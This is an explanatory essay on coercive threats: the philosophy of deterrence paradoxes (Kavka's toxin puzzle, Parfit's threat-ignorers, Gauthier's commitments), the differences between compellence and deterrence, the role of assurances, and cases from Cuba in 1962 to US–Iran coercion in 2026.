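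China did not give way so readily. In April 2025 Trump raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 145 per cent, and China answered with tariffs of 125 per cent and restrictions on exports of rare earths, which many industries need. In May the two governments each agreed to cut their tariffs by 115 percentage points. A week after announcing new tariffs on other countries, Trump had also suspended most of them for 90 days when bond markets fell. Each retreat gives the next target a reason to wait, and a president who backs down when markets fall appears to be weighing the costs, which makes him look less like a madman.

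The difficulty of making believable promises was evident in January 2026, when Trump threatened tariffs on eight European countries that opposed his attempt to acquire Greenland from Denmark. Six of them belonged to the European Union, which had accepted a trade deal with him the previous July. He withdrew the threat within days without acquiring Greenland, after announcing the framework of an agreement with NATO's secretary general. The European governments learned that a trade concession did not protect them from a new tariff threat over another issue.

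## Whether it is rational to carry out a threat that has failed

A leader who only pretends to be mad can stop pretending when the target refuses. A coercer whose bluffs would fool nobody has to mean its threat, and if the threat fails it must decide whether to do what it sincerely intended. Philosophers who studied nuclear deterrence in the 1970s and 1980s found that four plausible claims about this situation cannot all be true:

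1. A government should intend to retaliate if that is the only reliable way to prevent a terrible attack.
2. Sometimes it is the only reliable way, because the other side would see through a bluff.
3. If the attack comes anyway, retaliation would only add to the harm, so the government should not retaliate.
4. If it would be wrong to do something, it is wrong to intend to do it.

*Devil's Bargains and the Real World* (Lewis 1984) sets out responses to the problem that deterrence may require intending a retaliation that would be wrong to carry out. Anthony Kenny held that it is wrong to form the intention to retaliate, however useful it may be. David Gauthier held that it is right to retaliate if the threat fails. Lewis agreed with Gregory Kavka that it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to fulfil.

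*Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (Kavka 1978) gave the problem its standard form. Kavka imagined a nation that is confident it can deter a nuclear attack if it intends to retaliate, but fears that leaks or espionage would expose a bluff. The harm it threatens is about as great as the harm it wants to prevent, or smaller. Yet after an attack it would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate, because doing so would kill millions of innocent people and might produce enough fallout to destroy the human race. Kavka accepted that few real situations fit this description, since bluffing usually has some chance of success. The puzzle disappears if a machine retaliates automatically, because nobody then has to decide whether to carry out the threat.

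"Wrong" can mean immoral or contrary to one's own aims. Lewis pointed out that the two meanings coincide when the aims are good and the stakes are high. Only the second meaning matters in the threat game, where, after a refusal, the coercer loses 2 by punishing and nothing by backing down.

### Whether a rational agent can form the intention

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) poses the problem without a war or an adversary. A billionaire offers someone a million dollars for intending, at midnight tonight, to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin causes a day of painful illness but no lasting harm. If a reliable brain scanner detects the intention at midnight, the billionaire pays the money into the winner's bank account by ten the next morning. The winner may then change his mind and not drink the toxin.

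By the afternoon the person will either have the million or not, and drinking the toxin will only make him ill. He can foresee this at midnight, and if he expects not to drink the toxin, he does not intend to drink it. The contract forbids him to solve this problem by hiring a hypnotist, or a killer who will shoot him if he does not drink. Kavka concluded that people cannot intend whatever they like, because reasons for acting constrain intentions just as evidence constrains beliefs.

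The coercer in the threat game is in the same position. It wants to intend to punish a refusal, because a target that detected the intention would concede. But it knows that it would prefer to back down if the target refused, so it cannot form the intention just by deciding to. Kavka had argued in the earlier paper that a rational and morally good person could not intend useless nuclear retaliation, although a vengeful person could. The good person would first have to make himself vengeful, perhaps through re-education. Kavka thought that corrupting oneself in this way could be a duty, and that leaders who were already vengeful might do wrong by reforming themselves. He remarked that we tend to most admire the person who sincerely tries to corrupt himself and fails.

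Lewis argued that self-corruption would make retaliation rational only in a minimal sense. Someone who had acquired a desire for revenge would have a reason to retaliate, since doing so would satisfy that desire. But retaliation would not serve the person's desires as a whole if the new one did not fit with the rest.

### Judging the intention and the act separately

The claim that it is wrong to intend a wrong act has strong support in ordinary cases. If a man plans a murder but the victim dies of a heart attack first, we think no better of him. Nor do we excuse someone who resolves to kill his neighbour at the next insult but is never insulted again. Kavka argued that deterrent intentions are different. People usually form an intention because they want to do the thing or want what it will bring about, whereas a government forms a deterrent intention so that it will never have to act on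 it. The intention also affects the adversary's behaviour, and judging it only by the intended act ignores this effect.

Lewis gave a simpler defence. Forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are different acts, so one can approve of the first and condemn the second without contradiction. He wrote that, sadly, the right act may cause the wrong one. He judged people in the same way. If the crews of American missiles had sincerely resolved to take useless revenge to protect their country, they would be both great patriots and men prepared to commit a massacre, and Lewis saw no need to combine these judgements into a single verdict.

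Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, describes a case from the target's side, called "Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery". A man breaks into a house and hears the owner calling the police, who will take at least fifteen minutes to arrive. He orders the owner to open a safe full of gold within five minutes, or he will start shooting the owner's children one by one. Handing over the gold would be foolish, because the robber would probably kill the whole family before leaving to stop them from telling the police the make and number of his car. But if the owner ignores the threat, the robber will probably kill one child to show that he means it.

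The owner has read *The Strategy of Conflict*, and he has a drug that makes people very irrational for a short time. He drinks some before the robber can stop him. Soon he reels about the room, saying that he loves his children and so the robber should please kill them. When the robber tortures him, he cries, "This is agony. So please go on." No threat can now make him open the safe. He is also unlikely to note down the car's number, which gives the robber less reason to kill him. He may hurt himself or his children, but he has no gun, and the robber's best course is to flee.

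Parfit argued that, on any plausible theory, it was rational for the owner to take the drug, and that it would be irrational for him to restore his sanity while the robber is in the house. Yet what he does while drugged is plainly irrational. Parfit called this "rational irrationality". The case refutes the principle that acting on a motive cannot be irrational if it was rational to acquire the motive and would be irrational to lose it.

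The example does not show what a coercer should do after a threat fails, because the drugged man cannot weigh reasons. A coercer that had sincerely intended to punish would be thinking clearly when it had to choose.

### The case for acting as one intended

Gauthier originally argued, in 1984, that the coercer should punish. MacIntosh (1991) summarises the argument in *Retaliation Rationalized*. An intention is rational if forming it best serves the agent's aims, and if the intention is rational, so is acting on it. Gauthier thought it inconsistent to accept a deterrent policy but reject the actions it required. Lewis saw no inconsistency, because he considered adopting the policy and carrying it out to be separate acts.

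Ten years later, in *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) withdrew his defence of deterrence but kept part of the theory behind it. He imagined two farmers whose crops ripen a week apart. Both would do better if they harvested the two fields together, but the farmer whose crops ripen first is about to sell up and move to Florida. Once he has received help, returning it would only leave him worse off, so he will not return it if he considers only the future consequences of each act. His neighbour foresees this and does not help him, so each harvests alone.

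Gauthier thought a way of reasoning must be mistaken if it leaves people worse off by their own standards. He proposed that an agent should keep a commitment if doing so leaves it better off than it would have been without making any commitment. The farmer passes this test, since helping in return for help leaves him better off than harvesting alone. So does the person in the toxin puzzle, who ends up with a day's illness and a million dollars instead of neither. He should therefore drink the toxin, and because he can foresee that he will have sufficient reason to drink it, he can form the intention to do so.

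Many people find this absurd. Gauthier answered that it would be "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin". His opponents can agree that it is good to be such a person and still hold that drinking the toxin is irrational. Gauthier traced this reply to a false analogy with belief. A belief is true or false regardless of the reasoning that produced it, so a useful way of reasoning can lead to a false belief. But he denied that acts have a similar standard of success, independent of deliberation. In his view, a way of deliberating is rational if using it makes one's life go best, including through the promises it enables one to make. An act is rational if such deliberation supports it. Some decision theories proposed for AI likewise evaluate whole policies instead of single acts.

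### The coercer whose threat has failed

A coercer has to carry out a threat only after it has failed, whereas the farmer typically has to keep a promise after it has succeeded. In the threat game, a coercer that punishes a refusal ends up with −2, but it would have had 0 if it had never made the threat. Punishing therefore fails Gauthier's test, and the coercer should back down. If the coercer knows this beforehand, it cannot sincerely make the threat.

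In 1984 Gauthier thought it rational to carry out a failed threat if the coercer had expected to gain by making it. By 1994 he objected that the coercer has learned from the refusal that making the threat brought no gain, and would be disregarding that knowledge by punishing anyway.

Gauthier allowed an exception for general policies. Suppose a coercer adopts a policy of making threats and carrying out any that fail. It makes ten, and the target concedes eight times. The coercer gains 4 from each concession, or 32 in all, and loses 4 by punishing the two refusals, which leaves it 28 better off than with no policy. Gauthier would then call each punishment rational. But he excluded what he called apocalyptic threats, those that, if carried out, would lose the coercer more than the whole policy could gain. If punishment means a war in which the coercer would lose 100, one failure cancels the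 gains from 25 successes. The exception therefore does little to show that large-scale nuclear retaliation would be rational.

The policy argument also faces a serious objection. If backing down would make later targets less likely to concede, the coercer has an ordinary reason to punish and needs no special theory of rationality. If it would have no such effect, the 32 does not depend on what the coercer does next, and punishing only reduces its total. Gauthier has to answer that a coercer that reasoned this way could never have adopted the policy sincerely. That is a good reason to want to be a different kind of agent, but he and Parfit disagree about whether it is also a reason to punish.

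### The target that vowed to refuse

Parfit tested the same inference on the target of a threat. He imagined people who are transparent (unable to deceive anyone) and who never do what they believe will be worse for themselves. One of them could profit by becoming a "threat-fulfiller", who always carries out his threats. Everyone would believe him, and he could reduce the others to slavery by threatening to destroy them along with himself. Their best defence is to become "threat-ignorers", who disregard threats even when doing so will be worse for them. A threat-fulfiller will not threaten someone he recognises as a threat-ignorer, because the threat would fail and he would then have to carry it out.

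In Parfit's story, two such people share a desert island. One becomes a threat-fulfiller and forces the other to work for him by threatening to blow up the island with a bomb. He must leave the slave a life worth living, since otherwise the slave would have nothing to lose by refusing. Killing the master would not help, because the bomb explodes unless he regularly dials a secret number. The slave therefore makes himself a threat-ignorer by coming to believe that it is always rational to ignore threats. The slavery ends when the master sees this.

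Then the master, in a moment of forgetfulness, threatens to blow up the island unless the threat-ignorer hands over a coconut. The threat-ignorer knows that the threat is real, but he acts on his new belief and refuses, and both die. Parfit held that it was rational to acquire the belief, but that this does not make the refusal rational, since refusing was disastrous for the man and better for no one.

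Unlike the drugged owner, the islander weighs his situation and acts on a belief about what is rational. Parfit also argued on logical grounds that the usefulness of this belief is not evidence that it is true. Suppose the reason to adopt the belief comes from a theory that people should always do what is best for themselves. If the theory is true, the belief is false, because under the theory it is irrational to ignore a threat when doing so is so bad for oneself. If the theory is false, the fact that it recommends the belief is no evidence that the belief is true.

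This is a strong argument against anyone who begins with that theory of rationality, but Gauthier rejects the theory. On his later view, the islander should compare his whole life with the one he would have had without the vow. If he had enjoyed thirty years of freedom before the threat over the coconut, the comparison might favour refusing. Parfit would reply that those years are over and the man can still save his life by giving up a coconut. Parfit's position is more convincing, because it is hard to believe that past freedom gives the man a reason to die.

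In the threat game, a target that has vowed to refuse and faces certain punishment loses 10 by keeping its vow and 4 by breaking it. The table shows what each view implies for this target and for the coercer whose threat has failed, ignoring any effect on later disputes.

| View | Should the coercer punish? | Should the target refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Kavka, Lewis and Parfit | No, even if it was right to intend to | No, even if it was right to make the vow |
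| Gauthier in 1984 | Yes, if the threat was a good bet | Yes, if the vow was a good bet |
| Gauthier in 1994, for a single commitment | No, because it would have had 0 without the threat | No, if it would have lost only 4 without the vow |
| Gauthier in 1994, for a general policy | Yes, if the policy still leaves it better off | Yes, if the policy still leaves it better off |

A target's policy of refusing to concede might pass the last test if, for example, it prevents nine of ten threats from being made. The target then loses 10 by refusing the tenth, whereas it would have lost 40 by conceding to all ten.

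### Where the two cases differ

The arguments for punishing and for refusing have the same form. Each agent adopted a disposition to influence what the other would do, the disposition failed, and acting on it now brings only a loss. Anyone who thinks a target should refuse because its vow was rational must explain why a coercer should not punish for the same reason.

Ordinary reasoning already supports refusing a coercer that has not committed itself, so the target needs a special disposition to refuse only when the coercer seems likely to punish. The coercer needs a special disposition to punish whenever it makes a threat, because punishing would always hurt it.

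A coercer can avoid the problem by making no threats, but a target cannot choose whether someone threatens it. If everyone ignored threats, nobody would gain by making them and nobody would have to suffer to keep a vow. Parfit thought that transparent people would probably do best to become people who ignore threats and keep their promises. Gauthier suggested that a policy of resistance might be the rational response to a would-be threatener, and that threats might be altogether irrational among fully rational people.

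But this advantage depends on who commits first. Parfit noted that the master on the island had foolishly not threatened to disregard any change in the slave's dispositions. If the master had made that threat, the slave's becoming a threat-ignorer could have led straight to the explosion. The slave would then have been like a driver in Chicken who throws out his steering wheel after his opponent has already done so.

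Retaliating also differs morally from refusing a threat, because a government that retaliates kills innocent people itself, while a target that refuses leaves the decision to do harm with the coercer. Kavka's moral puzzle is therefore harder for the coercer than for the target. But the target's refusal may still endanger others. In Parfit's robbery, for example, the owner would have endangered his children if he had simply refused.

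### What the parties would actually know

Philosophers stipulate in their cases that the agent knows its act will be useless. Lewis thought this made the cases irrelevant to real nuclear deterrence. He compared the paradox to a bargain in which the Devil offers to save seven souls in return for one, which a Christian should dismiss because the Devil cannot save souls. After a nuclear attack, a president would know that there had been many explosions, but not how much of the country would survive or which response would best protect what was left. A counterattack might destroy unfired enemy weapons or help stop the war, but it might also provoke further attacks. Lewis argued that a president could rightly leave the decision until after an attack, intending to retaliate only if it seemed right then, and that this prospect would be frightening enough to deter an enemy.

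American planners also looked for forms of retaliation that would serve a purpose, and had more confidence in the results. In *Deterrence*, Amadae (2015) recounts how President Jimmy Carter came into office hoping for disarmament, but nobody could believe a man of his scruples would order massive revenge. In 1980 he signed a directive that prepared the United States to fight a prolonged nuclear war. His defence secretary later said the aim was to cripple the Soviet state's military and political power, not strictly its industry and people. Retaliation that might help to win a war is easier to justify than revenge, and a threat of it is closer to a warning. But Amadae thinks the plan rested on an illusion, because neither superpower could maintain nuclear dominance over the other.

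Uncertainty also makes it easier for the target to keep a vow to refuse, because refusing is a sacrifice only when the target thinks the chance of punishment is above its critical risk.

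## Deterrence, compellence and assurance

In the threat game, the target loses 4 by conceding, regardless of what the coercer demands or does next. In practice, the demand and the coercer's later behavior can both matter a great deal. A government may find it easier to leave a disputed island alone than to hand over one it already holds, even if the two islands are equally valuable. It may also refuse a demand it would otherwise accept because it expects another to follow.

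In *Arms and Influence*, Schelling chose the word "compellence" for threats meant to make someone act, because "coercion" covers deterrence as well and "compulsive" had come to mean something else. Political scientists were slow to take up the subject. In *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001*, Sechser (2011) searched security articles published in political science journals between 1960 and 2006 and found 152 with "deterrence" or "deterrent" in the title, and four with "compellence" or "compellent".

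### Who has to act

A deterrent threat leaves the first move to the target, whereas a compellent threat usually requires the coercer to start something. Schelling explained the difference with the example of a car parked across a road. The parked driver can wait, and anyone who wants to get past has to decide whether to ram him. A driver who threatens to ram the parked car is in a weaker position, because he would have to choose the collision himself. He can shift that choice to the parked driver only by going too fast to stop, and he must do so while the parked driver still has time to get out of the way.

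In compellence, the coercer often begins harming the target before it complies and continues until it does. In June 1945 French troops were occupying northern Italy's Aosta Valley, which France hoped to annex. President Truman told Charles de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it withdrew, and the French gave way.

Compellent pressure has to be something the coercer can endure for as long as it takes, and it must leave the target able to comply. In the film *A High Wind in Jamaica*, a pirate captain holds a knife to a captive's throat to make him say where some money is. The captive keeps quiet and the mate laughs, because a dead man cannot tell them where it is. A deterrent threat can involve far more destruction, since the coercer never has to carry it out if it works.

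Suppose the coercer in the threat game spreads the punishment over ten days, so that each day lowers the target's payoff by 1 and the coercer's by 0.2. The target does better by conceding only if it expects more than four further days of punishment. Even once it has started, the coercer must therefore convince the target that the punishment will continue.

American policy towards Cuba in 1962 included both kinds of threat. Kennedy first warned the Soviet Union not to put offensive missiles on the island. When he learned in October that it had done so, he demanded their removal.

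| | Deterrence: "Do not install missiles" | Compellence: "Remove the missiles" |
|---|---|---|
| **First move** | Moscow, by sending missiles | Washington, by imposing a blockade or attacking |
| **Timing** | Moscow decides when to test the threat, if ever | Washington has to set the pace |
| **Deadline** | None needed | Needed, or Moscow can delay while it finishes the missile sites |
| **Demand** | Fairly clear: leave things as they are | Needs details: which weapons, how soon, and who checks |
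| **Harm** | Never begins if Moscow complies | Pressure begins at once and ends when Moscow complies |

By the time Kennedy decided to resist, the missiles would stay in Cuba unless he acted. Schelling thought the Americans were lucky to find a compellent step, the blockade, that left the next decision to Moscow, as a deterrent threat would.

Schelling held that a compellent threat needs a deadline because "otherwise tomorrow never comes". The target cannot comply in time if the deadline is too short, and has no need to comply if it is too long. The deadline must also fit the timing of the demand. In Schelling's example, it would make no sense to threaten to bomb Cuba within days if the Soviet withdrawal was not due for weeks. A coercer that cannot keep up the pressure until compliance is complete needs a pledge, a hostage or the ability to resume the pressure. Sechser treats the value of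 deadlines as an open question and notes that compellent threats rarely include an explicit one, since leaders like to keep their options open.

An order to stop is simpler than an order to go back, which leaves open how far. When the United States began bombing North Vietnam in 1965, it may not have known which kinds of Northern help the insurgents in the South most depended on. Schelling suggested that Washington may have been demanding a result and leaving the method to Hanoi, like a father who tells his son to get better grades. A target can try to produce a result and fail, or succeed without trying, so the two sides may disagree about whether it has complied and whether the bombing should stop.

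### Why compellence may be harder

Many scholars think compellence is harder than deterrence. Schelling attributed this to the burden of the first move. If the target refuses, a compeller that has not yet acted must choose to start a fight, and each day it waits gives the target more reason to think it never will.

Complying with a compellent demand is also more visible than complying with a deterrent one. China never had to admit that American threats kept it away from Quemoy, and it went on saying that it would take the island when it chose. The Soviet Union could not plausibly claim that it had been planning to remove its missiles from Cuba anyway. The political scientist Robert Art argues that the pain and humiliation of compellence arouse a target's passions more directly than deterrence does. If visible submission added 3 to the target's loss from conceding in the threat game, that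 loss would rise to 7 and the critical risk would rise from 40 to 70 per cent.

A coercer can reduce the humiliation of complying by making its demands privately or leaving them vague. Critics complained in 1965 that President Johnson had not said clearly what he wanted from Hanoi. Schelling replied that if every European journalist had known exactly what Johnson was demanding, any compliance would have been embarrassingly public. But this remedy conflicts with the need for a clear demand.

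Some scholars draw on the psychological finding that people tend to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, since complying with a compellent threat means accepting a loss. Suppose the target feels losses twice as strongly as gains. If it must give up something worth 4, the concession and the punishment both count double, so its critical risk stays at 40 per cent. If it must refrain from taking something worth 4, it only forgoes a gain, so only the punishment counts double and the critical risk falls to 20 per cent. In this example, loss aversion makes deterrence easier and leaves compellence as hard as before.

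Barry Posen offered another reason in 1996, arguing that giving in to a compellent threat, unlike a deterrent one, invites further demands. A state that complies with a deterrent threat hands nothing over, and the coercer learns only that the state will refrain from the forbidden action.

The evidence for these explanations is uneven. Psychologists have often observed loss aversion in individuals, but governments decide differently. Schelling pointed out that Japan's surrender in 1945 depended on changes in who held authority in Tokyo as well as changes of mind. The arguments about the first move and humiliation rest mainly on reasoning and cases such as Cuba and Vietnam. Researchers have tested the fear of further demands more directly, using historical data and an experiment.

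The two kinds of threat are also difficult to compare. When deterrence succeeds, nothing happens, and nobody can be sure that the target ever meant to act. Failures of compellence are much easier to see. Researchers have counted how often compellent threats succeed, but they have no equally reliable figure for deterrence.

### Who is changing the status quo

These arguments assume that both sides agree on who is trying to change the status quo, but often they disagree. Khrushchev presented the missiles in Cuba as a defence against an American invasion. On that account, the missiles were a deterrent, and Kennedy was trying to compel the Soviet Union to remove them. Kennedy could answer that he only wanted to restore the situation of a few months earlier.

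The problem has affected research as well as diplomacy. In the 1980s Paul Huth and Bruce Russett compiled a set of historical cases in which a state had tried to deter an attack on a third party. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein objected in 1989 that many of these cases could equally be examples of compellence. In the 1950s the United States threatened China to protect Taiwan, but Beijing saw the threats as an attempt to make it accept an unnatural division of the country. In 1903 an American threat protected Panama, which had just broken away from Colombia, but it also forced Colombia to leave the revolt uncrushed and accept the loss of a province. If Lebow and Stein are right about such cases, a success rate calculated from the data would mix the two kinds of threat.

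Sechser classifies threats only by the material situation when they are made, regardless of who has the better claim. A threat is compellent if it demands a material change and deterrent if it aims to prevent one. By this rule the threats over Taiwan and Panama were deterrent, because China did not hold Taiwan and Colombia had not recovered Panama. Sechser also does not count China's 1950 warning against crossing into North Korea as compellent. Washington had already approved the advance, but American troops had not yet crossed, so China was not demanding a material change.

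Oddly, under this rule a state that seizes territory first and threatens afterwards is practising deterrence. In 1996 Greece and Turkey took turns planting flags on a small Aegean island and warning each other to give up their claims. Sechser does not count these warnings as compellent, because each side had already taken what it wanted and the other could comply by doing nothing.

Sechser's rule is sensible for assembling data, since two researchers applying it should usually reach the same answer. It is a weaker guide to how a target will react, because loss aversion and humiliation depend on what the target thinks belongs to it. A Chinese leader who regarded Taiwan as stolen could experience an American deterrent threat as a demand to accept a loss. But the rule captures the practical burden of the first move fairly well, because that burden depends on who must act first.

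### What a concession buys

"One more step and I shoot" can stop an intruder only if he believes that he will be safe if he stops. Schelling concluded that every coercive threat needs a matching assurance, since a threat is meant to give the target a choice. He admitted that he sometimes made vague threats to get angry with his own children. One child was beginning to take the threat seriously when another pointed out that "Daddy's mad already", which meant that obeying could no longer prevent his anger.

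Assurances are easier to believe in deterrence than in compellence. If a gunman threatens to shoot an intruder unless he stays back, each day that the intruder complies and isn't shot gives him more evidence that the gunman will keep his promise. If the gunman instead orders him to retreat a mile, the intruder has no such evidence before he complies, and he must also trust that the gunman will not then demand a second mile.

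Even so, deterrence can fail for lack of a credible assurance. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, by Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, cites Thomas Christensen's study of Mao Zedong's telegrams from the Korean War. Christensen argued that when American forces crossed into North Korea in October 1950, Mao concluded that war with the United States was inevitable. He therefore dismissed later American promises of restraint and, on this account, saw nothing to gain by staying out of Korea.

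As with leaders who seem mad, harm or new demands may follow a concession. The prospect of new demands raises the target's critical risk. Suppose that after each concession the coercer returns with probability *r* and demands something else worth 4. A refusal ends the demands, whether or not the coercer punishes it. A target that always concedes loses 4 now, another 4 with probability *r*, another with probability *r*², and so on. Its average loss is 4/(1 − *r*). Refusing costs it 10*p*, where *p* is the probability of punishment, so it does better to concede only if

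*p* > 0.4 / (1 − *r*).

| Chance of a new demand after each concession | Average cost of always conceding | Critical risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 40% |
| 25% | 5.3 | 53% |
| 50% | 8 | 80% |
| 60% | 10 | 100% |

If the chance of a new demand is above 60 per cent, the target should refuse even if punishment is certain. The critical risk is the same if the target plans to concede now and refuse next time, because it would lose 4 immediately and, with probability *r*, face the same risk of punishment later.

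The calculation assumes that refusing ends the demands. If the coercer were equally likely to make more demands whether the target conceded or refused, those demands would add the same amount to the target's losses either way, and the critical risk would again be 40 per cent. Expecting more demands is a reason to refuse only if refusing makes them less likely or conceding makes the target less able to resist them.

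Iraq faced a related problem before the American invasion of 2003. The political scientist Robert Jervis observed that Washington had undercut its threats by refusing to promise that Saddam Hussein could stay in power if he gave up his forbidden weapons. Also in 2003, Libya's leader, Qaddafi, agreed to dismantle his nuclear programme after repeatedly seeking and receiving assurances that the United States would not try to overthrow him. In 2011 the United States joined a military intervention that helped overthrow him. The assurances had worked, but the intervention gives other governments a reason to distrust future ones.

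### Why strength can be a handicap

A powerful state can easily punish a refusal, so its threats are credible, but it can also easily return with another demand. If a weak coercer would punish a refusal with probability 0.5 and make a new demand after a concession with probability 0.1, the target's critical risk is about 44 per cent. The probability of punishment is higher than this, so the target should concede. If a much stronger coercer would punish with probability 0.9 but make a new demand with probability 0.6, the critical risk rises to 100 per cent, and the target should refuse.

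In *Goliath's Curse* (2010), Sechser argued that strong states often fail at coercion because weak targets fight to build a reputation for toughness that will discourage further demands. On this account, a state may rationally fight a war it expects to lose. Cebul and colleagues offer a simpler explanation. A target may expect the coercer to make intolerable demands later whether or not it concedes now. Conceding would then give up something valuable without preventing a fight, so the target has reason to resist even if it doesn't care about its reputation.

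In a 2016 study of the historical record, Sechser found that targets were more likely to resist coercers that were nearby, had attacked them before or could project military power over long distances. Each of these characteristics makes future demands more likely. But he acknowledged that his data could not show what the targets were thinking.

Strong states may also fail because they ask for more. Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* models a coercer that chooses the size of its demand without knowing how much the target will tolerate. Suppose every target would give up something worth 2 to avoid a war, but only half would give up something worth 6, and the coercer will fight if the target refuses. A weak coercer that would lose 4 in a war does better to ask for 2, which it gets for certain, than to ask for 6, which would bring it 1 on average. A strong coercer that would lose only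 1 in a war gets 2.5 on average by asking for 6, so it makes the larger demand and fails half the time. The model also implies that coercion succeeds more often against targets known to be resolute, because coercers ask less of them.

The Soviet demands on Finland in 1939 fit both arguments. Stalin wanted islands, a naval base and a new border to protect Leningrad from a German attack. He was confident the Finns would not dare to fight, and he barely reduced his demands. Finland refused, and the war that followed may have killed 127,000 Soviet soldiers. Finland had to give up more territory than Stalin had originally demanded, so refusing was a mistake if judged by the land alone. But Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania accepted Soviet bases that autumn, and Stalin annexed all three the following year.

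### An experiment on assurances

Cebul and colleagues surveyed 1,028 Americans in March 2018 to test the effects of power and past restraint. The respondents read a scenario set in 2025, in which China demands that the United States recognise Chinese sovereignty over the Senkaku Islands, which Japan administers and China calls the Diaoyu. The Chinese leader says he looks forward to peaceful relations but threatens "active measures" if Washington refuses. American experts in the scenario say this means provocations against US forces in the East China Sea.

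The researchers randomly varied whether China or the United States had military superiority in the region. They also varied whether China had kept to a 2020 agreement dividing another group of islands with Vietnam or had since pressed Vietnam for more. The respondents, acting as policy advisers, judged how likely China was to challenge American forces after a refusal and after a concession. They also chose a response on a four-point scale, from accepting the demand to rejecting it at all costs.

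| | China has military superiority | China kept its agreement with Vietnam |
|---|---|---|
| **Belief in the threat (five-point scale)** | 0.45 higher | no significant effect |
| **Belief in the assurance (five-point scale)** | 0.21 lower | 0.35 higher |
| **Willingness to resist (four-point scale)** | 0.20 lower | 0.25 lower |

These estimates control for respondents' backgrounds and political views. A record of restraint made respondents about 13 per cent less willing to resist and did not make the threat less believable, which suggests that a coercer can be trustworthy without seeming weak.

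Power made the assurance less credible, as the theory predicts, but it strengthened the threat about twice as much, so a stronger China was more likely to get its way. The experiment therefore supports the mechanism behind the supposed curse of strength but did not produce the curse. Cebul and colleagues point out that the typical respondent thought China as likely as not to carry out its threat, so military superiority could still make the threat much more convincing. If a target is already sure that the coercer will punish a refusal, more power may plausibly do little except make the assurance harder to believe, but they did not test this.

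The respondents were also members of the public, who learned about China's record in two or three sentences from experts. The researchers argue that officials think further ahead and so should worry about assurances at least as much as the public. Officials would also have to decide which parts of a long and contradictory record to believe.

Some ways of making a threat credible weaken the assurance that the target will be spared if it complies. Max Abrahms found this "credibility paradox" in terrorism. Extreme violence makes a group's threats more believable, but governments infer that its aims are extreme too and doubt that it would stop if they gave in. Reid Pauly's *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (2024) describes a more general assurance dilemma, in which the steps a coercer takes to show that it will punish defiance can also convince the target that it will punish compliance.

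The dilemma limits the usefulness of the commitment devices strategists had recommended. A coercer that binds itself must be unable to back down if the target refuses but still able to stop if the target concedes. Massing an army on a border may make it harder to back down, but if the army is expensive to keep there and ready to attack, it also makes it harder to stop. A coercer can reduce the problem by building a record of keeping its word, or by giving the target something the coercer would lose by breaking its promise.

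### The attack on Iran

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran while American and Iranian officials were still negotiating. Vinjamuri's *In Iran, Trump Abandons a US Strategy of Coercive Diplomacy* (2026) reports that Trump had said he wanted a diplomatic solution that would keep Iran from having nuclear weapons and end its uranium enrichment. His secretary of state, Marco Rubio, insisted that Iran's ballistic missiles also had to be dealt with. The largest American military build-up in the Middle East in decades made the threat of attack credible.

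It was much less clear what Iran would get by complying. In 2015 it had accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief, under the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action. Trump withdrew from the agreement in 2018, partly because it did not cover missiles or Iran's activities in the region. Iran therefore had grounds to expect that another agreement limited to enrichment would not satisfy him for long. The United States had also joined Israeli air strikes on Iran in June 2025.

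The last round of indirect talks took place in Geneva on Thursday 26 February. Iran's foreign minister said both countries were showing greater seriousness. On Friday, Trump said he was "not happy" with Iran but had not made a final decision about using force, and Vice President JD Vance met the Omani foreign minister, who was mediating. The attack began the next day. Trump announced it in a video, calling on Iranians to overthrow their leader.

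*Why Deterrence and Compellence Failed Against Iran*, from the Brazilian think tank CEBRI, describes the aftermath of the strikes, which killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. His son Mojtaba succeeded him. Iran attacked American and allied targets in several Gulf states and restricted traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's oil and liquefied natural gas exports. Pakistan helped arrange a ceasefire in April. According to Pakistan Link (2026), Trump warned that month, "If there's no deal, fighting resumes."

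In June the two governments signed an interim agreement with promises on both sides. According to Associated Press' *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026), Iran was to dilute its highly enriched uranium, and the United States waived sanctions so Iran could sell its oil freely. The agreement also provided for an end to an American naval blockade, the reopening of the strait and a $300 billion reconstruction package. It gave the parties 60 days to reach a final settlement.

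The agreement lasted only a few weeks. Krauss (2026) reports in *The 60-day deadline for an Iran peace deal is expiring* that a week after the signing, Iran began firing on ships using a route along the coast of Oman under American military supervision. The United States struck Iran, which retaliated against Arab countries hosting American forces. By 11 July Trump had declared the ceasefire over, although he said talks would continue. The deadline passed on 17 August with the two sides further apart than in June.

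The strait illustrates the baseline problem. The agreement gave Iran a vaguely defined role in managing traffic, which Iran used to claim control of the waterway. Tehran saw ships that avoided its route as violating the new arrangement, and firing on them as defending it. Washington wanted to restore the prewar freedom of passage. Each government could describe its own threats as deterrence and the other's as compellence.

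The conflict had not ended by early December 2026. *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* (Salem, 2026) reported that, after his party did badly in the November midterm elections, Trump gave his clearest indication yet that diplomacy could avert another major round of fighting. But on 1 December he said that the United States was not seeking an agreement "in any way, shape, or form". Two days later, CBS News' *Iran claims more tankers hitting sea mines in Strait of Hormuz* reported that the blockade was in force again and had redirected 163 commercial vessels.

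A blockade has several of the features that Schelling recommended for compellence. Its effects build up slowly, the navy can lift it if the target complies, and in the meantime the target has to decide what to do. But the target must also know what would end it. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump: US 'waiting' on Iran* reported that on 4 December Trump said of the Iranians, "we're waiting for them". He repeated that Iran would never have a nuclear weapon, but did not say what Iran would have to do to end the blockade.

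Analysts disagree about why coercion failed. Vinjamuri emphasises shifting aims and weak promises. The administration had several reasons to want a different Iran, so it struggled to limit its demands to one objective, and Trump's withdrawal from the 2015 agreement made it harder for him to commit the United States to a limited deal. CEBRI also criticises the confused objectives and says Trump's changing statements damaged confidence in American commitments, but it puts more weight on resolve. In its view, the United States showed that it could inflict damage but not that it would sustain the effort needed to compel Iran. It argues that success would require clearer aims and a long-term commitment, possibly including operations to drive Iranian forces from the strait.

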